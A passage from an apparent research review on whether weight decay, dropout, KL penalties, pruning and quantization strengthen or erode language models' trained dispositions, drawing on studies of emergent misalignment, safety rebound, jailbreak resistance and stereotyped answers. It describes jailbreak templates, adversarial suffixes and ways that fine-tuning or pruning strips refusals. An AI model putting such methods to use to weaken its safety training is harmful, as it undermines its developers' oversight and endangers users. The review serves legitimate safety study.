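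Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 rare but informative features, each present 4% of the time, and 1,000 uninformative ones that were always present. On test examples that contained some of the informative features, dropout reached 73% accuracy, while an L2 penalty reached 66%. *Altitude Training* (2014) also describes dropout as favouring rare features and confident predictions more than an L2 penalty does.

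This suggests that dropout and weight decay could have opposite effects on the same exception in a partially aligned model. If a rare cue, such as a role-play opening, reliably leads the model to comply, an L2 penalty would tend to weaken that link, while dropout could leave it in place. Dropout might even amplify a disposition, because it penalizes confident predictions less and so favours probabilities far from 50%.

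That last possibility is doubtful for strong dispositions. Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, argue that the approximation breaks down when dropout changes the model's output a lot, and that the true penalty does not fall as confidence rises. Wager and colleagues had already noted that their formula tends to underestimate the penalty for very confident predictions. A model that refuses 99% of the time is making very confident predictions, so the formula is a poor basis for predicting that dropout would make it refuse even more often.

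If only one weight is nonzero, the exact dropout penalty stays below 0.69, the loss from guessing 50%, however large that weight becomes. Dropout can therefore allow a model to rely heavily on a single feature. The penalty usually rises without limit if two weights grow together. Helmbold and Long also constructed pairs of data sources where, with the same settings, dropout was much more accurate than an L2 penalty on one source and much less accurate on the other. So even in a one-layer model, neither method is better for every dataset.

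Dropout resembles an L2 penalty even less in networks with more layers. Helmbold and Long (2017) describe a small network that outputs 0 when the correct answer is 8, for a squared error of 64. With dropout the average error is 54, so the "penalty" on these weights is −10, which is actually a reward. In deep networks the penalty also depends on the correct answers, whereas in the one-layer models of Wager and colleagues it depends only on the inputs and the model's predictions. The dropout penalty can also grow exponentially with depth in cases where an L2 penalty grows about linearly. Formulas for one-layer models therefore can't show which dispositions dropout would strengthen in a deep network.

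Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights first, regardless of curvature. If each contribution in the worked example came from a single weight equal to it in size, pruning the smaller one would take the refusing model to +1.0 and the complying model to −1.2. With only two opposed contributions, magnitude pruning always amplifies the current disposition, because it removes the smaller contribution first and the larger one determines the behaviour. With more contributions, pruning can reverse the disposition. A model with one contribution of +1.0 and three of −0.4 has a net of −0.2, and pruning the three smaller ones would take it to +1.0.

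### A theory in which the number of parameters sets the sign

The worked example treats the contributions as given. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) derives the effect of regularization from the data and the size of the model. The paper studies linear regression with an L2 penalty, fitted to data from two groups of people. The model forms random combinations of the input features and learns a weight for each. The number of combinations stands in for the size of a neural network.

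Bias here means the gap in prediction error between the groups. The paper divides the gap for a single model trained on both groups by the gap between two models, each trained on one group. A ratio above 1 counts as bias amplification. If separate models had errors of 0.10 and 0.14 and a joint model had errors of 0.10 and 0.18, the ratio would be 0.08/0.04, or 2.

Weak regularization generally gives a ratio above 1 when the model has more parameters than training examples, and below 1 when it has fewer. Strengthening the regularization moves the ratio toward 1 in both cases, so it reduces bias amplification in a large model but undoes a beneficial effect in a small one. When the model has about one parameter per example, the ratio first falls below 1 and then rises above it as regularization weakens. The paper treats shorter training as equivalent to a stronger penalty, based on the match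 between early stopping and L2 penalties from Ali and colleagues.

The paper's simulations agree closely with its formulas. The paper also tests an image classifier trained on red and green handwritten digits, with wrong labels on 5% of the red ones and 25% of the green ones. As training went on, the joint model's error gap stayed fairly small while the gap between separate models became much larger, as the theory predicted. This comparison varied training time, not model size, so it supports the theory but doesn't test the change of sign in a realistic network.

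Bias amplification in this sense also differs from amplifying a disposition. It compares joint training with separate training, whereas a developer wants to know how applying a regularizer changes a model's behaviour. A strong enough penalty also pulls both the joint and separate models toward predicting zero for everyone, so their error gaps match. A ratio of 1 under strong regularization therefore doesn't mean that the penalty preserved anything.

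It isn't obvious how to count parameters per example for a language model. The rank-2 LoRA adapter described earlier adds 49,152 weights to one large matrix. If a developer trained it on 6,000 examples of 200 tokens each, there would be about eight weights per example but one for every 24 tokens. These two counts would put the adapter on opposite sides of the point where the theory predicts a change of sign.

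### Where the simplified models stop applying to language models

The shrinkage formulas assume that the loss is a parabola around one best solution. In a large network, this approximation holds only locally, because the curvature changes as the weights move. A strong regularizer could push a model into a region where the directions of highest curvature are different.

The L2 formula also assumes that training has reached a balance between the data and the penalty, but language model pretraining usually ends before then. If D'Angelo and colleagues are right that weight decay in large language models works like a change to the learning rate, calculating which directions survive at the balance point may not help much in predicting its effect in practice.

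Most language models are also trained with a different optimizer from the one in the formulas. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* notes that weight decay is not equivalent to an L2 penalty under adaptive optimizers such as Adam. AdamW, the usual choice, divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size but does not divide the decay. Where the gradient step and the decay balance, the effective penalty strength for a weight is roughly the decay coefficient times that typical gradient size. If well-supported weights also have larger gradients, AdamW penalises them more heavily, which would narrow the gap between strong and weak directions. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that AdamW settles where an L2 penalty of some other strength would, but only under simplifying assumptions.

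The timing of a regularizer can matter as much as its strength. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2025) reports that weight decay has effects on training that persist after it is switched off. Two models with identical final settings could therefore end up with different weights if one had stronger decay earlier in training.

The hardest part of applying this calculation to a real model is getting the inputs. The worked example started from known contributions to refusal, each with a known curvature, but neither is given for a real model. A real model's curvature comes from the training loss, which during pretraining mostly reflects how well the model predicts ordinary text. A direction can matter a great deal for predicting text but hardly at all for refusals. Until researchers can measure both the support for a direction and its effect on a disposition, they can use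 the formulas to explain why amplification, erosion and reversal are all possible, but not to predict which one a particular language model will show.

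## Finding what a regularizer pulls toward

The formulas in the last section shrink weights toward zero, but a developer who fine-tunes a model usually starts from a finished chat model, which makes "existing disposition" ambiguous. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on bad medical advice and makes it broadly misaligned. The base model had no settled habit of refusing, the chat model refused harmful requests, and the fine-tuned model offers harmful suggestions unprompted. A regularizer that restored the chat model's disposition would undo the misalignment, while one that preserved the fine-tuned model's disposition would keep it. To predict a regularizer's effect, we therefore need to know its reference point, the weights or model it pulls toward.

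### Four regularizers and their reference points

Penalties on weights can share one rule. If w̃ is a weight after an ordinary gradient step and w_ref is its reference value, then

w_new = w̃ − ηλ(w̃ − w_ref)

Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, use this rule with the pretrained weights as w_ref. If ηλ is 0, the penalty does nothing, and if it is 1, every step returns the model to its pretrained weights. Setting w_ref to zero gives ordinary weight decay. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) had already compared the two reference points in image models.

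Weight decay on all weights pulls them toward zero, whatever the model was like before. A language model with every weight at zero would give all tokens the same probability, so it would have no disposition, good or bad, and no competence.

Weight decay on a LoRA adapter also pulls weights toward zero, but only those in the two added matrices, A and B. The adapted model uses W₀ + BA, so if BA shrinks to zero, only the frozen model is left. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025) confirms that this decay acts as the nuclear-norm penalty described earlier, applied to BA, the change from the frozen model.

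Early stopping adds no penalty. When a weight starts at w₀ instead of zero, the earlier formula for t steps of gradient descent becomes

w_t = w* + (1 − ηh)^t · (w₀ − w*)

where w* is still the value that best fits the data and h is the curvature. Fewer steps leave more of w₀ in place, so the reference point is the checkpoint from which the run started.

A KL penalty compares output probabilities instead of weights:

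loss = training loss + λ · KL(p_ref ‖ p)

where p holds the trained model's probabilities and p_ref holds those of a reference model. The developer chooses the reference model, and it need not be the one that training started from. If the data give an answer with probability q, and the model is flexible enough to match any probability, the loss is lowest at

p = (q + λ · p_ref)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model ends halfway between the data and the reference.

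### One setting, opposite consequences

Suppose a single weight equals the logit of a model's rate of acceptable answers, and the curvature is 1. A mostly safe model starts at +2, or 88% acceptable, and trains on flawed data that favour −2, or 12%. A flawed model starts at −2 and trains on good data that favour +2. The table shows where each model ends up with a penalty strength of 1 for full weight decay and the KL penalty, and 2 for adapter decay. Early stopping ends training after seven steps with η = 0.1.

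| Regularizer | Reference point | Safe model after flawed data (88% before) | Flawed model after good data (12% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12% | 88% |
| Weight decay on all weights | Zero weights | 27% | 73% |
| Weight decay on a new adapter | Frozen starting model | 50% | 50% |
| Early stopping | Starting checkpoint | 48% | 52% |
| KL penalty | Starting model | 50% | 50% |
| KL penalty | A safe model | 50% | 88% |

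The settings that keep the safe model near 50% instead of 12% also keep the flawed model near 50% instead of 88%. They protect the starting disposition against the data, whether that disposition is good or bad. Neither model ends up further from 50% than it began, so this isn't amplification. Full weight decay, by contrast, weakens whatever the data teach, and its result at the balance point doesn't depend on the starting model.

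Only the KL penalty toward a safe model protects the safe model without obstructing the repair of a flawed one. It requires a trustworthy reference, such as a copy saved before the flaw appeared. A developer who has such a copy might use it instead of repairing the flawed model, unless the flawed model has since learned something useful.

With LoRA, the reference point can depend on a seemingly routine step, merging an adapter into the frozen weights. If a flaw lies in an adapter that is still separate from the original chat model, continuing to train that adapter with weight decay pulls toward the original model and helps the repair. If the developer has merged the adapter and started a new one, the same decay pulls toward the flawed model. In the example, the repair would reach 88% in the first case and stop at 50% in the second.

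Pulling toward pretrained weights can also hinder image classifiers on ordinary tasks. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that it did worse than pulling toward zero when the new images were unlike the pretraining images. Even when the pull helps, closeness to the starting weights may not be the reason. *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020) reports that on a dataset of dog photographs, which are similar to the pretraining images, the distance from the starting weights grew a lot within a few iterations and then levelled off.

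Tian and colleagues found that a strong pull toward the starting weights made the model fit poorly, while a weak one regularized too little. Their remedy applies the pull only to layers where the current gradient step would reverse the progress made so far. This would allow a consistent repair, but it would also allow changes from flawed data that pushed consistently in one direction, because the rule depends on whether learning is steady, not on whether it is good.

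### Testing penalties against emergent misalignment

Experiments directly support the protective half of the example. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets of subtly harmful answers. One contained insecure code, and the others bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples and a LoRA adapter.

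Two of the five defences they tested are generic regularizers, while the other three refer to the content of behaviour, for example by mixing in safe answers. The KL penalty used the original chat model as its reference, which the training program could consult by switching the adapter off. The feature-distance penalty, called LDIFS, instead added the squared distance between the two models' internal activity at every fifth layer:

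loss = training loss + λ · ‖x − x_ref‖²

where x and x_ref are the activity of the trained and original models. The program computed both penalties on the fine-tuning examples alone, so neither directly constrained the answers to unrelated questions on which broad misalignment appears.

The table gives the share of misaligned answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, with λ = 0.1 for the KL penalty and 1.0 for feature distance. "Broad" means general questions, and "narrow" means questions on the subject of the training data.

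| Training data | Broad, no penalty | Broad, feature distance | Broad, KL | Narrow, no penalty | Narrow, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 26.8% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 20.2% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The KL penalty cut broad misalignment by at least 90% on every dataset, and by 86% to 100% on the larger model. Incoherent answers to the general questions also became much rarer, so they don't explain the drop in harmful answers. Each figure comes from a single run, but the reductions are much larger than the variation between random seeds reported earlier for insecure code.

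The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect, even when Kaczér and colleagues varied its strength a hundredfold. It also left narrow misalignment unchanged, which suggests that it barely constrained training. A much stronger version might work, so the result is weak evidence against penalising feature distance in general.

The runs also show that a regularizer may do little at an ordinary setting. They all applied weight decay to the adapter, with a coefficient of 0.01 and a peak learning rate of 0.0001. Over about 340 steps, this would shrink an adapter weight by at most 0.03%. The decay pulled toward the safe starting model, but far too weakly to matter.

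Stronger adapter decay might not have helped much either. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) notes that different adapters can give identical predictions on the training data. Weight decay favours the smallest of these. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that making a model generally misaligned can take a smaller weight change than making it narrowly misaligned. If so, the smallest adapter that fits the bad examples could be one that makes the model generally misaligned.

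### What the KL penalty cost

The penalty also reduced narrow misalignment, which Kaczér and colleagues count as a drawback because it means the model learned less from its training data. Tuning λ to 0.03 avoided this for the model trained on insecure code, which kept almost all its narrow misalignment (50.2%) while its broad misalignment fell to 0.5%. With medical advice, the same setting left broad misalignment at 10.3%. Raising λ to 0.3 eliminated broad misalignment but also cut narrow misalignment to 6.6%.

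Kaczér and colleagues then tried harmless tasks. In one, OpSwap, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions whose symbols had changed meaning, so a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38% on the three versions with changed symbols. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%. On the version with the usual meanings, the model scored 48% with the penalty and 37% without it.

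The weighted-average formula given earlier doesn't predict such a complete failure, since with λ = 0.1 the data should count ten times as much as the reference. One possible reason is that the penalty was measured in the other direction, as KL(p ‖ p_ref), which grows without limit as the reference model's probability for a new answer approaches zero. Implementations also differ in how they add up the penalty over tokens, so a coefficient that seems safe in one may be far too strong in another.

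The penalty did less harm on more realistic tasks than on OpSwap, which is artificial. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, accuracy rose from zero to 41.6% without the penalty and 44.6% with it. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on school mathematics with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with λ = 0.1, but fell to 61% with λ = 1.0.

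Kaczér and colleagues did not try to repair a misaligned model while penalising its distance from where it started. OpSwap is the closest test of that half of the example, because the correct answers contradict what the starting model would confidently say. The OpSwap results suggest that repair would be hardest where the flawed model is most confident. The penalty's protection may also end once the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence from Soligo and colleagues that broad misalignment returns after a little further training without it.

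### Elasticity and the pull of earlier training

Fine-tuning can move a model back toward earlier behaviour even without a penalty. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency elasticity. The paper treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data, with limited capacity to share among datasets. When the model is trained on a small new dataset, its fit to each old dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen roughly 1,000 times faster than the fit to the pretraining data. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring more.

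The derivation assumes the model trained on all the datasets together, but developers train in stages. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. These assumptions make the experiments important, and the experiments test two predictions.

Ji and colleagues' first prediction, which they call resistance, is that moving a model away from its pretrained behaviour is harder than moving it back. They saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on the answers of another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier checkpoint's answers were easier to predict.

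The other prediction, rebound, is more directly relevant to amplification. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers were safer at first but less safe after the unsafe training. Their safety fell quickly and then levelled off. The same happened with models trained to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

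How far a model drifts back also depends on the new data. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on different selections of 3,000 examples from one harmless dataset. In the Qwen model, examples with large gradients raised the success rate of harmful requests from 2.1% to 18.4%, while examples with moderate gradients raised it to 5.8%. The large-gradient examples also left both models closer to their pretrained versions and further from their aligned ones. But their gradients pointed only slightly more toward the pretrained weights, and only in the final layers, so a simple pull toward those weights is at most part of the explanation.

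### A rebound force in both directions

Elasticity might seem to imply that training always drifts toward harm. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, instead derive a force that acts on good and bad dispositions alike. Let S be the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. In their simplest case, where answers are one token long and training on one token doesn't affect the others, a training step changes S by

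ΔS = η · S(1 − S) · [D + (1 − S)C₋ − S·C₊]

D is the driving force. It is positive when the training data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its misaligned ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force. C₊ measures how concentrated the aligned answers are. It is 1 if the model always gives the same aligned answer and 0.1 if it gives ten different ones equally often. C₋ is the same measure for misaligned answers.

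If both kinds of answer are equally concentrated, with C₊ = C₋ = C, the rebound force is (1 − 2S)C. At S = 90% it is −0.8C, at 10% it is +0.8C, and at 50% it is zero. On the logit scale the factor S(1 − S) drops out, so the pull toward 50% grows with the strength of the disposition in either direction. If the training data match the model's own outputs, the driving and rebound forces cancel exactly, so the model doesn't drift.

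Huang and colleagues tested this by training some models on safe answers and then unsafe ones, and others on harmful advice and then good advice. Both groups returned quickly to their original scores, however long the first stage had lasted. The experiments therefore support a rebound in both directions more clearly than they support the prediction that stronger dispositions rebound harder. Most of these reversals also used data that opposed the first stage, so it is difficult to tell how much of the return came from a rebound and how much came from the new data.

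A further experiment came closer to separating them. Models that had learned one fixed refusal lost their safety faster than models that had learned varied refusals, even when they were later trained on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. This result matches the role of C₊ in the formula.

A model that returns to its original score still retains effects of its earlier training. Huang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on safe answers and then reversed its behaviour. Afterwards, the model gave the tokens of those answers an average probability of 32% to 35%, compared with 25% in the original model. Models with longer earlier training also relearned the behaviour faster, whether it was safe or misaligned. Two models can therefore have the same measured disposition but respond differently to the next round of training.

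### The conflict with simple amplification

Simple amplification requires a slope b above 1 in the before-and-after logit equation, but pulling every model toward 50% gives a slope below 1. In the rebound that Ji and colleagues observed, the models that started safest ended least safe, which implies a negative slope.

These experiments tested further training, not regularizers. Huang and colleagues set weight decay to zero, so it can't have caused the rebound they saw. A regularizer could still amplify a disposition when nothing else changes the model. During fine-tuning, its reference point determines whether it opposes the rebound or adds to it. For a safe chat model, a penalty on distance from that model counters the drift back toward pretrained behaviour, while a penalty on distance from the base model strengthens it.

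For an emergently misaligned model, the rebound helps repair it, which may be why 120 examples of secure code were enough in OpenAI's experiment. Penalising distance from the misaligned checkpoint would then hinder a recovery that might otherwise need very little data.

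## Pruning a safety-trained model

The claim that generic regularizers amplify dispositions began with an experiment on light pruning. Later experiments used heavier pruning, and in most of them the models lost trained habits.

### The experiment behind the amplification claim

Hasan and colleagues used a pruning method called Wanda, short for "weights and activations". Wanda runs the model on some sample text, known as calibration data, and gives each weight a score:

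score = |w| × ‖x‖

Here w is the weight and ‖x‖ is the size of its inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares over the calibration text. For each output of a layer, Wanda ranks the incoming weights by score and sets the lowest-scoring share to zero. A weight of 0.9 whose inputs have size 1 scores 0.9, while a weight of 0.2 whose inputs have size 10 scores 2.0. Wanda therefore removes the 0.9 weight before the 0.2 weight, the reverse of the order in magnitude pruning.

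The square of a weight's score is the total squared change in the layer's output, over the calibration text, when only that weight is removed. Wanda therefore keeps the weights that matter most for processing the calibration text. If that text contains no harmful requests, a weight that matters only for refusing them can get a low score.

Hasan and colleagues pruned three chat models with 7 billion weights each. Meta had trained LLaMA-2 Chat with reinforcement learning from human feedback, while Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2 had only been fine-tuned on examples. They tested the models on 2,250 prompts, made by putting each of 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak templates. The tasks fell into five categories, including misinformation and cybercrime. The templates used role-play, disguised the request as a different sort of task, or told the model it had special permissions.

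They pruned only the attention layers, to 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity, without further training. A judge model sorted the answers into refusals, failed attempts and successful attempts. Failed attempts also counted as successful jailbreaks, so a model couldn't look safer just by becoming incoherent.

LLaMA-2 Chat was the safest model before pruning and gained the most, with refusals rising by an average of 8.5% across the five categories. Its resistance peaked at 20% sparsity, and at 30% the pruned model was less safe than the unpruned one. Vicuna improved moderately. Mistral, which often refused nothing in some categories, showed no real gain.

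A loss of ability probably doesn't explain the extra refusals. At 20% sparsity, LLaMA-2's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 48.3% to 47.5%, and its score on school mathematics from 19.7% to 18.2%. Hasan and colleagues instead attribute the gain to regularization. They measured how much of the attention from the harmful task's words went to other words in the task rather than to the surrounding template. This share also peaked at 20% sparsity, which suggests that the template distracted the pruned model less.

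They also tested Wanda on linear regression with correlated inputs, deleting the lowest-scoring 30% of the weights. The error on new data fell in 11 of 12 settings, but by at most about 2%. This supports the idea that Wanda can act as a regularizer, but it doesn't show that the regularizer strengthens whatever disposition a model has.

### Whether the results show amplification

Mistral's failure to get worse is only weak evidence against amplification, because a model that refuses almost nothing can hardly refuse less.

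A uniform shift toward refusal would produce much the same pattern. A shift of 0.35 on the logit scale raises one model's refusal rate from 60% to 68%, but another's only from 5% to 7%.

The three models differ in their training as well as their starting safety. Only LLaMA-2 Chat was trained with human feedback, and perhaps pruning helps models trained that way, however safe they were to begin with.

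An automated attack on LLaMA-2 provided little further evidence. For each of ten harmful requests, a program searched for extra text that would make the model comply. It succeeded on 4 of the 10 with the unpruned model, and on 5, 4, 0 and 4 at sparsities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Hasan and colleagues report p = 0.03 for the drop to zero. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives about 0.09 before correcting for the four sparsities tried. The apparent gain was at 30% sparsity, where the ten templates had shown a loss of safety. Hasan and colleagues suggest that a stronger attack requires stronger regularization, but chance is a simpler explanation.

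A larger test used the same templates with requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Unpruned LLaMA-2 refused 5,699 of 5,720. The pruned versions refused 5,704 at 10% sparsity, 5,706 at 20% and 5,695 at 30%. Refusals again peaked at 20%, but that was seven more than the unpruned model, which already refused almost every request.

Hasan and colleagues conclude that light pruning improves safety if the model has had enough safety training, and that heavier pruning reverses the gain. This is a narrower claim than amplification. Their data fit it, although only one model showed the full pattern.

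*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) pruned the weights responsible for harmful content. Refusals then rose in models with alignment training and fell in models without it, as amplification predicts. But harmful output declined in both groups, which looks like a shift toward safety instead.

That method also chooses weights according to the behaviour they produce, so it isn't a generic regularizer. The same is true of the pruning in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), which targets unsafe behaviour and raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2%. These results show that deleting weights can make a model safer, but not that Wanda will delete the right ones.

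### Refusals under heavier pruning

LLaMA-2 did best at 20% sparsity, but Hasan and colleagues pruned only the attention layers, which hold about a third of the model's weights. They had therefore removed about 6% of the whole model. Most later studies remove half the weights in every layer.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, pruned LLaMA-2 Chat and LLaMA-3 Instruct. They ran Wanda once with ordinary instructions as calibration data and once with harmful requests that LLaMA-2 had refused. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that the models failed to refuse, first in plain form and then with an adversarial suffix, which is text designed to break refusals.

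| Model | Pruning at 50% sparsity | Plain request | With suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | None | 16% | 9% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 17% | 13% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 17% | 24% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Magnitude | 60% | 35% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | None | 1% | 1% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 1% | 4% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 4% | 13% |

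None of the pruned models refused more than the original in either column. Wanda barely affected LLaMA-2's refusals of plain requests, but it made the suffix attack more successful. The results for magnitude pruning may overstate the harm, because any answer without a standard refusal phrase, including gibberish, counted as a failure.

The choice of calibration data considerably affected the pruned model's safety. When the calibration text included refusals, the weights that produce refusals presumably received larger inputs, so they scored higher and more of them survived. Two developers could therefore apply Wanda to the same model at the same sparsity and get different levels of safety. Calibrating on refusals also makes Wanda somewhat less generic, because it uses information about good behaviour.

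Chhabra and Khalili then looked for the cause inside the models. A single direction in the internal activity still controlled refusal after pruning, but that direction had changed. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.34 to 0.90. Chhabra and Khalili argue that this change explains the loss of safety.

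Their figures give some reason to doubt that. In both models, calibrating on refusals moved the direction further than calibrating on ordinary instructions, yet did less harm. In LLaMA-2, for example, the similarity between the old and new directions was 0.35 with refusals and 0.54 with ordinary instructions. Some of the apparent movement may also come from the method, which often took the two directions from different layers or positions in the prompt.

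Another possible reason is that refusals depend on relatively few weights. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually removed the neurons most important to safety while training the rest of the model to take over their role. The resulting models withstood pruning attacks much better, which suggests that concentrating safety in a few places makes it fragile. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) found that, at a pruning ratio of 30%, three models refused more often when pruning spared the parts that matter for alignment than under ordinary or random pruning.

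von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, tested two other models after Wanda had removed half their weights. Refusals of requests for misuse fell from 87% to 78% in LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 91% to 86% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Since both models started well above 50%, this could be erosion or a shift toward compliance, but it isn't amplification.

In the jailbreak test, both models resisted 87% of jailbreaks before pruning, but afterwards LLaMA resisted 91% and Qwen only 35%. If these figures are correct, the starting rate can't have determined the outcome. However, the judge agreed with human raters on only 8 of 13 sampled answers. The paper also lists exactly 35.00 for Qwen under three different compression methods, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

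Combining such tests into one score can hide the damage. LLaMA's overall safety score was 100.7% of the original because gains on tests of jailbreaks and excessive caution offset the lost refusals of misuse. von Rad and colleagues also found no correlation between the safety and the general ability that the compressed models kept (ρ = −0.04), so a good score on ordinary benchmarks doesn't mean a pruned model is safe.

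Removing half the weights in no fixed pattern saved almost no running time, because ordinary hardware still processes the zeros. Removing two of every four neighbouring weights did make the model faster, because some chips can exploit that pattern. LLaMA pruned this way refused only 60% of misuse requests, compared with 78% when pruned without a pattern. A developer who prunes for speed may therefore lose more refusals than most experiments on Wanda suggest.

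Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, used an even cruder method, removing between an eighth and a quarter of the blocks of layers from four small chat models. The models' safety score, which averages refusals of unsafe prompts with compliance on harmless ones, kept only 29% to 64% of its margin above chance. Pruning also badly damaged other abilities, with the models keeping at most 5% of their original score for using software tools, so some may simply have become unable to produce a proper refusal.

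### Losing the habit of saying "unknown"

The largest of these experiments, in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026), measured social bias instead of refusals. It used 12,148 questions from the BBQ test. Each question describes two people and asks something that the description doesn't settle, such as which of an older and a younger person is bad with computers. The model can name the person who fits the stereotype, name the other person, or answer "unknown", and "unknown" is always the correct answer.

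The study pruned Gemma-2-9b, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini with Wanda, magnitude pruning and random pruning, each at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% sparsity. Every model answered each question five times, for a total of almost 2.4 million answers. The table gives the share of stereotyped answers under Wanda.

| Model | Unpruned | 50% sparsity | 70% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.332 |
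| Phi | 0.149 | 0.144 | 0.381 |
| Mistral | 0.282 | 0.519 | 0.405 |

Mistral's rate of stereotyped answers nearly doubled at 50% sparsity, while Gemma's and Phi's hardly changed. At 70%, all three models gave stereotyped answers more often than before pruning.

A developer relying on perplexity, the usual check, would have missed the change in Mistral. This measure of how poorly a model predicts text rose by only 3.5% at 50% sparsity. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that Wanda is riskier than cruder methods because it keeps a model fluent while increasing its bias. They suggest that Wanda keeps the weights that matter for ordinary text and discards those that make the model withhold judgment. The effect of calibration data on refusals in Chhabra and Khalili's experiment fits this account.

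A rise in stereotyped answers can have two causes. The model might lean more strongly toward the stereotype when it names someone, or it might keep the same lean and answer "unknown" less often. Dividing the number of stereotyped answers by the number of answers that name a person distinguishes these causes. A model with no lean would score 50%.

| Model | Sparsity | "Unknown" | Stereotyped person | Other person | Stereotyped share of people named |
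|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 92.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 92% |
| Gemma | 70% | 33.7% | 33.2% | 33.1% | 50% |
| Phi | None | 79.8% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 74% |
| Phi | 70% | 27.0% | 38.1% | 34.9% | 52% |
| Mistral | None | 60.5% | 28.2% | 11.3% | 71% |
| Mistral | 70% | 26.5% | 40.5% | 33.0% | 55% |

At 70% sparsity, the models had largely stopped abstaining and leaned less toward the stereotype. Gemma's answers almost exactly matched random guessing among three options. By the definitions used here, both dispositions had eroded, although the total number of stereotyped answers rose.

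This calculation has a weakness, because the pruned models named people on many questions where the unpruned models had abstained. Unpruned Gemma named someone in only 7% of its answers, and those may have come from the questions where it was most biased. If pruning added many near-random answers to other questions, the overall lean would fall even with Gemma's bias on the original questions unchanged.

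Of these results, Mistral at 50% sparsity comes closest to showing an amplified bias, though this is one model at one of the four pruning strengths. Rath and Maliakkal report that Mistral's share of "unknown" answers fell steadily as sparsity rose, so at 50% it must have been at least the 26.5% seen at 70%. Since 51.9% of all answers were stereotyped, Mistral chose the stereotyped person at least 71% of the time when it named someone, which is about the rate before pruning. Mistral therefore abstained less often, while its bias stayed about the same or grew.

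Rath and Maliakkal also counted the questions to which an unpruned model never gave a stereotyped answer in five attempts. At 70% sparsity, between 48% and 59% of these drew at least one stereotyped answer. Guessing would produce a similar result, so these answers may not reflect new biases. A model that guessed independently each time would name the stereotyped person at least once on 87% of questions, and one that guessed once and repeated that answer would do so on 33%.

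Random pruning, the control, was far more destructive than Wanda at the same sparsity. At 30%, it raised Mistral's perplexity from 4.4 to about 41,600, so the model could no longer produce sensible text. The test for amplification requires a control that matches the damage Wanda does, not just the number of weights it deletes. Without one, these results can't show whether abstaining is especially vulnerable to Wanda or would suffer from any change that did similar damage.

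### How quantization compares

Quantization makes a model smaller by storing every weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. At moderate settings, it usually changes refusals less than removing half the weights does. In von Rad and colleagues' experiments, LLaMA refused 87% of misuse requests before quantization, and 87% and 89% after quantization with two 4-bit methods. Qwen refused 91% before, and 88% and 89% after. Chhabra and Khalili found that quantization barely changed the refusal direction, which had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original.

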